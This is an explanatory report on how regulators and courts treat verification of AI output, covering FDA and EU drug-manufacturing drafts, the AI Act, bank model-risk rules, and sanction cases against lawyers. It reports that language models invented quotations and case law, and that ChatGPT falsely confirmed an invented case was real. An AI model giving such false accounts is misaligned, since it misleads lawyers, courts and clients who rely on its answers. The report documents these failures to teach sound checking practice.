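| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Picks trial participants who can go home after a dose | Checks how full each vial is from images |
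| Other evidence | None | Staff measure the volume in a sample from every batch |
| Influence of the model | High | Low |
| Harm from a wrong decision | High: a life-threatening reaction away from hospital | High: patients may get the wrong dose |
| Risk | High | Medium |

The sample lowers the risk for Drug B because measuring the volume doesn't depend on the images or the model. A second model looking at the same images would help much less, since a smudge on the lens could cause errors in both. The draft doesn't discuss adding a second model. Its only direct reference to combining models is a request that companies describe any "ensemble methods" they use, which doesn't treat a panel of models more favorably than a single one.

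The FDA also asks companies to test a model on data not used to develop it and to report confidence intervals with the results. One measure it suggests is negative predictive value. If a "positive" is an answer that the check flags, negative predictive value is the share of passed answers that are right. This equals 100% minus the residual error, so a drug company can report the residual error in terms the agency already uses.

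If a person works with the model, the draft recommends that the company measure how well the two perform together, because that person may follow the model's mistakes. A company that tested the model alone and assumed that a pharmacist would catch most of its errors wouldn't meet this recommendation.

Annex 22 lists independent review by several experts, validated equipment and laboratory tests as examples of suitable ways to verify the answer key. It advises against using generative AI to create test data or labels, and a company that does so must fully justify it. Using a strong model to write the key for a weaker one would therefore be hard to defend, and would also hide any errors the two models share.

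The draft would also require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 96% of cracked vials, a model that catches 94% would fail. The company has to know the inspectors' figure first, and many organisations have never measured how often their staff make mistakes. The annex applies these standards only to the simpler models it allows in critical work, but it suggests that companies consider the same principles when they use language models in other work.

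The AI Act doesn't mention validation by a second model. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which the supplier must state in the instructions, but sets no minimum. It also allows backup systems, but describes them as a way to keep a product working when something fails, rather than to check its answers. The Act does require people to check some results. Under Article 14, an organisation generally can't act on a match from a remote system that identifies people by their faces or other physical traits until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

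For medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA (2026) is considering an approach modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. In a discussion paper published in August, it suggests a two-part assessment, with benchmark tests and clinical confirmation, to establish that a device performs as intended before it reaches patients. The comment period closed on 19 October. The FDA asks questions in the paper and sets no requirements, so a maker can't yet know whether agreement with another model would count towards either part.

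### A lawyer who checked one model with others

Courts have been more direct, because every lawyer who files a document already has a duty to check it. The case closest to checking with a panel of models is *Noland v. Land of the Free*, which the California Court of Appeal decided on 12 September 2025. In the lawyer's opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were invented. According to the opinion, as quoted in the blog post *AI sanctions reach CA* (2025), many of the cited cases didn't discuss the subject the lawyer cited them for, and a few didn't exist.

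Mixon (2025), in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, reports that the lawyer used ChatGPT to improve his brief and then ran the text through Claude, Gemini and Grok to catch errors. Another article in the same newspaper, the Daily Journal, says he used all four to draft his briefs. Mixon's account carries more weight because he is the managing attorney of the court that decided the case.

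Mixon concludes that "AI cannot verify AI" and that the tools amplified one another's inventions. The case doesn't establish either point in general. It shows that the other three models failed to prevent the filing, but not what the lawyer asked them to do, whether they could search a legal database, or whether any of them raised a doubt that he ignored. They also reviewed a finished text rather than answering the same question separately. A model asked to look for errors in a fluent brief may correct the grammar and leave the quotations alone.

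The court warned that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer "has not personally read and verified", whether it came from AI or anywhere else. In the opinion, as quoted by TDCAA (2025), the court called reading the cited authorities a fundamental duty. The lawyer would have fallen short of this duty even if Claude, Gemini and Grok had caught every invented quotation. A model can help find a case or flag a suspicious one, but the responsible lawyer still has to read it.

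A California appellate court fined a lawyer $10,000, rejecting his defence that he hadn't known AI could invent legal sources. The court also referred him for professional discipline and ordered that his client receive a copy of the opinion, according to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion* (2025).

Although the court found the appeal frivolous, it refused to award the opposing lawyers their fees. They hadn't reported the invented quotations and seem to have learned of them only when the court raised the matter, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025). Firms therefore have a practical reason to check their opponents' citations as well as their own.

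Asking the same model again is no safer. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that led to the $5,000 fine described in the first section, a lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it had invented was real, and ChatGPT said yes. The court fined the lawyers partly because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them.

Later decisions take the same approach. In November 2025, the California Court of Appeal (2025) relied on *Noland* in *Schlichter v. Kennedy* when it found that another lawyer had given no good reason to avoid sanctions for invented authorities. In April 2026, a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a product built for legal research, so lawyers still need to check the output of specialist tools.

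In *Ayinde v Haringey*, decided in June 2025, England's High Court ruled that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. Its examples included the National Archives' database of judgments and the official law reports. The court didn't name the other two common checks, comparing models and reading a model's reasoning, and neither satisfies the duty.

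### Who remains answerable

None of these texts shifts responsibility to a model, but they place it on different people:

| Rules | Who is answerable | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The supplier and the organisation that uses the system | The supplier states accuracy and limits; the user assigns competent people to oversee it |
| US bank guidance | The bank | Choose controls that suit the risk |
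| SS1/23 | The bank, through a named senior manager | Maintain a framework for managing model risk |
| FDA draft | The drug company | Meet its legal duties whatever technology it uses |
| Annex 22 draft | The manufacturer's qualified staff | Ensure that a language model's output is suitable for its non-critical use |
| Court decisions | The lawyer who files the document | Read and verify every citation |

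Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what human oversight involves, because naming a responsible person doesn't ensure that this person can catch mistakes. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, because doctors with 20 hours of training on AI still did worse when its recommendations contained errors. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require hospitals to measure that share by planting known errors.

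Under Annex 22, a company that tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision must monitor that person's training and performance, as it would for any manual process, and show that they do the job well. Depending on the risk, the person may have to review every output.

A person's approval may carry little legal weight if they nearly always follow the system. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally makes the choice. Data protection law then gives the applicant additional rights, including the right to have a person intervene.

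A bank can test whether its loan officers question the model's recommendations. Suppose they follow the model in 990 of 1,000 cases. The model could be very good, or the officers could rarely question it, and the agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two. If the bank adds 50 test applications with recommendations it knows are wrong, and the officers follow 40 of them, then the officers are missing most of the model's errors, and the bank has found this out before an examiner or a court does.
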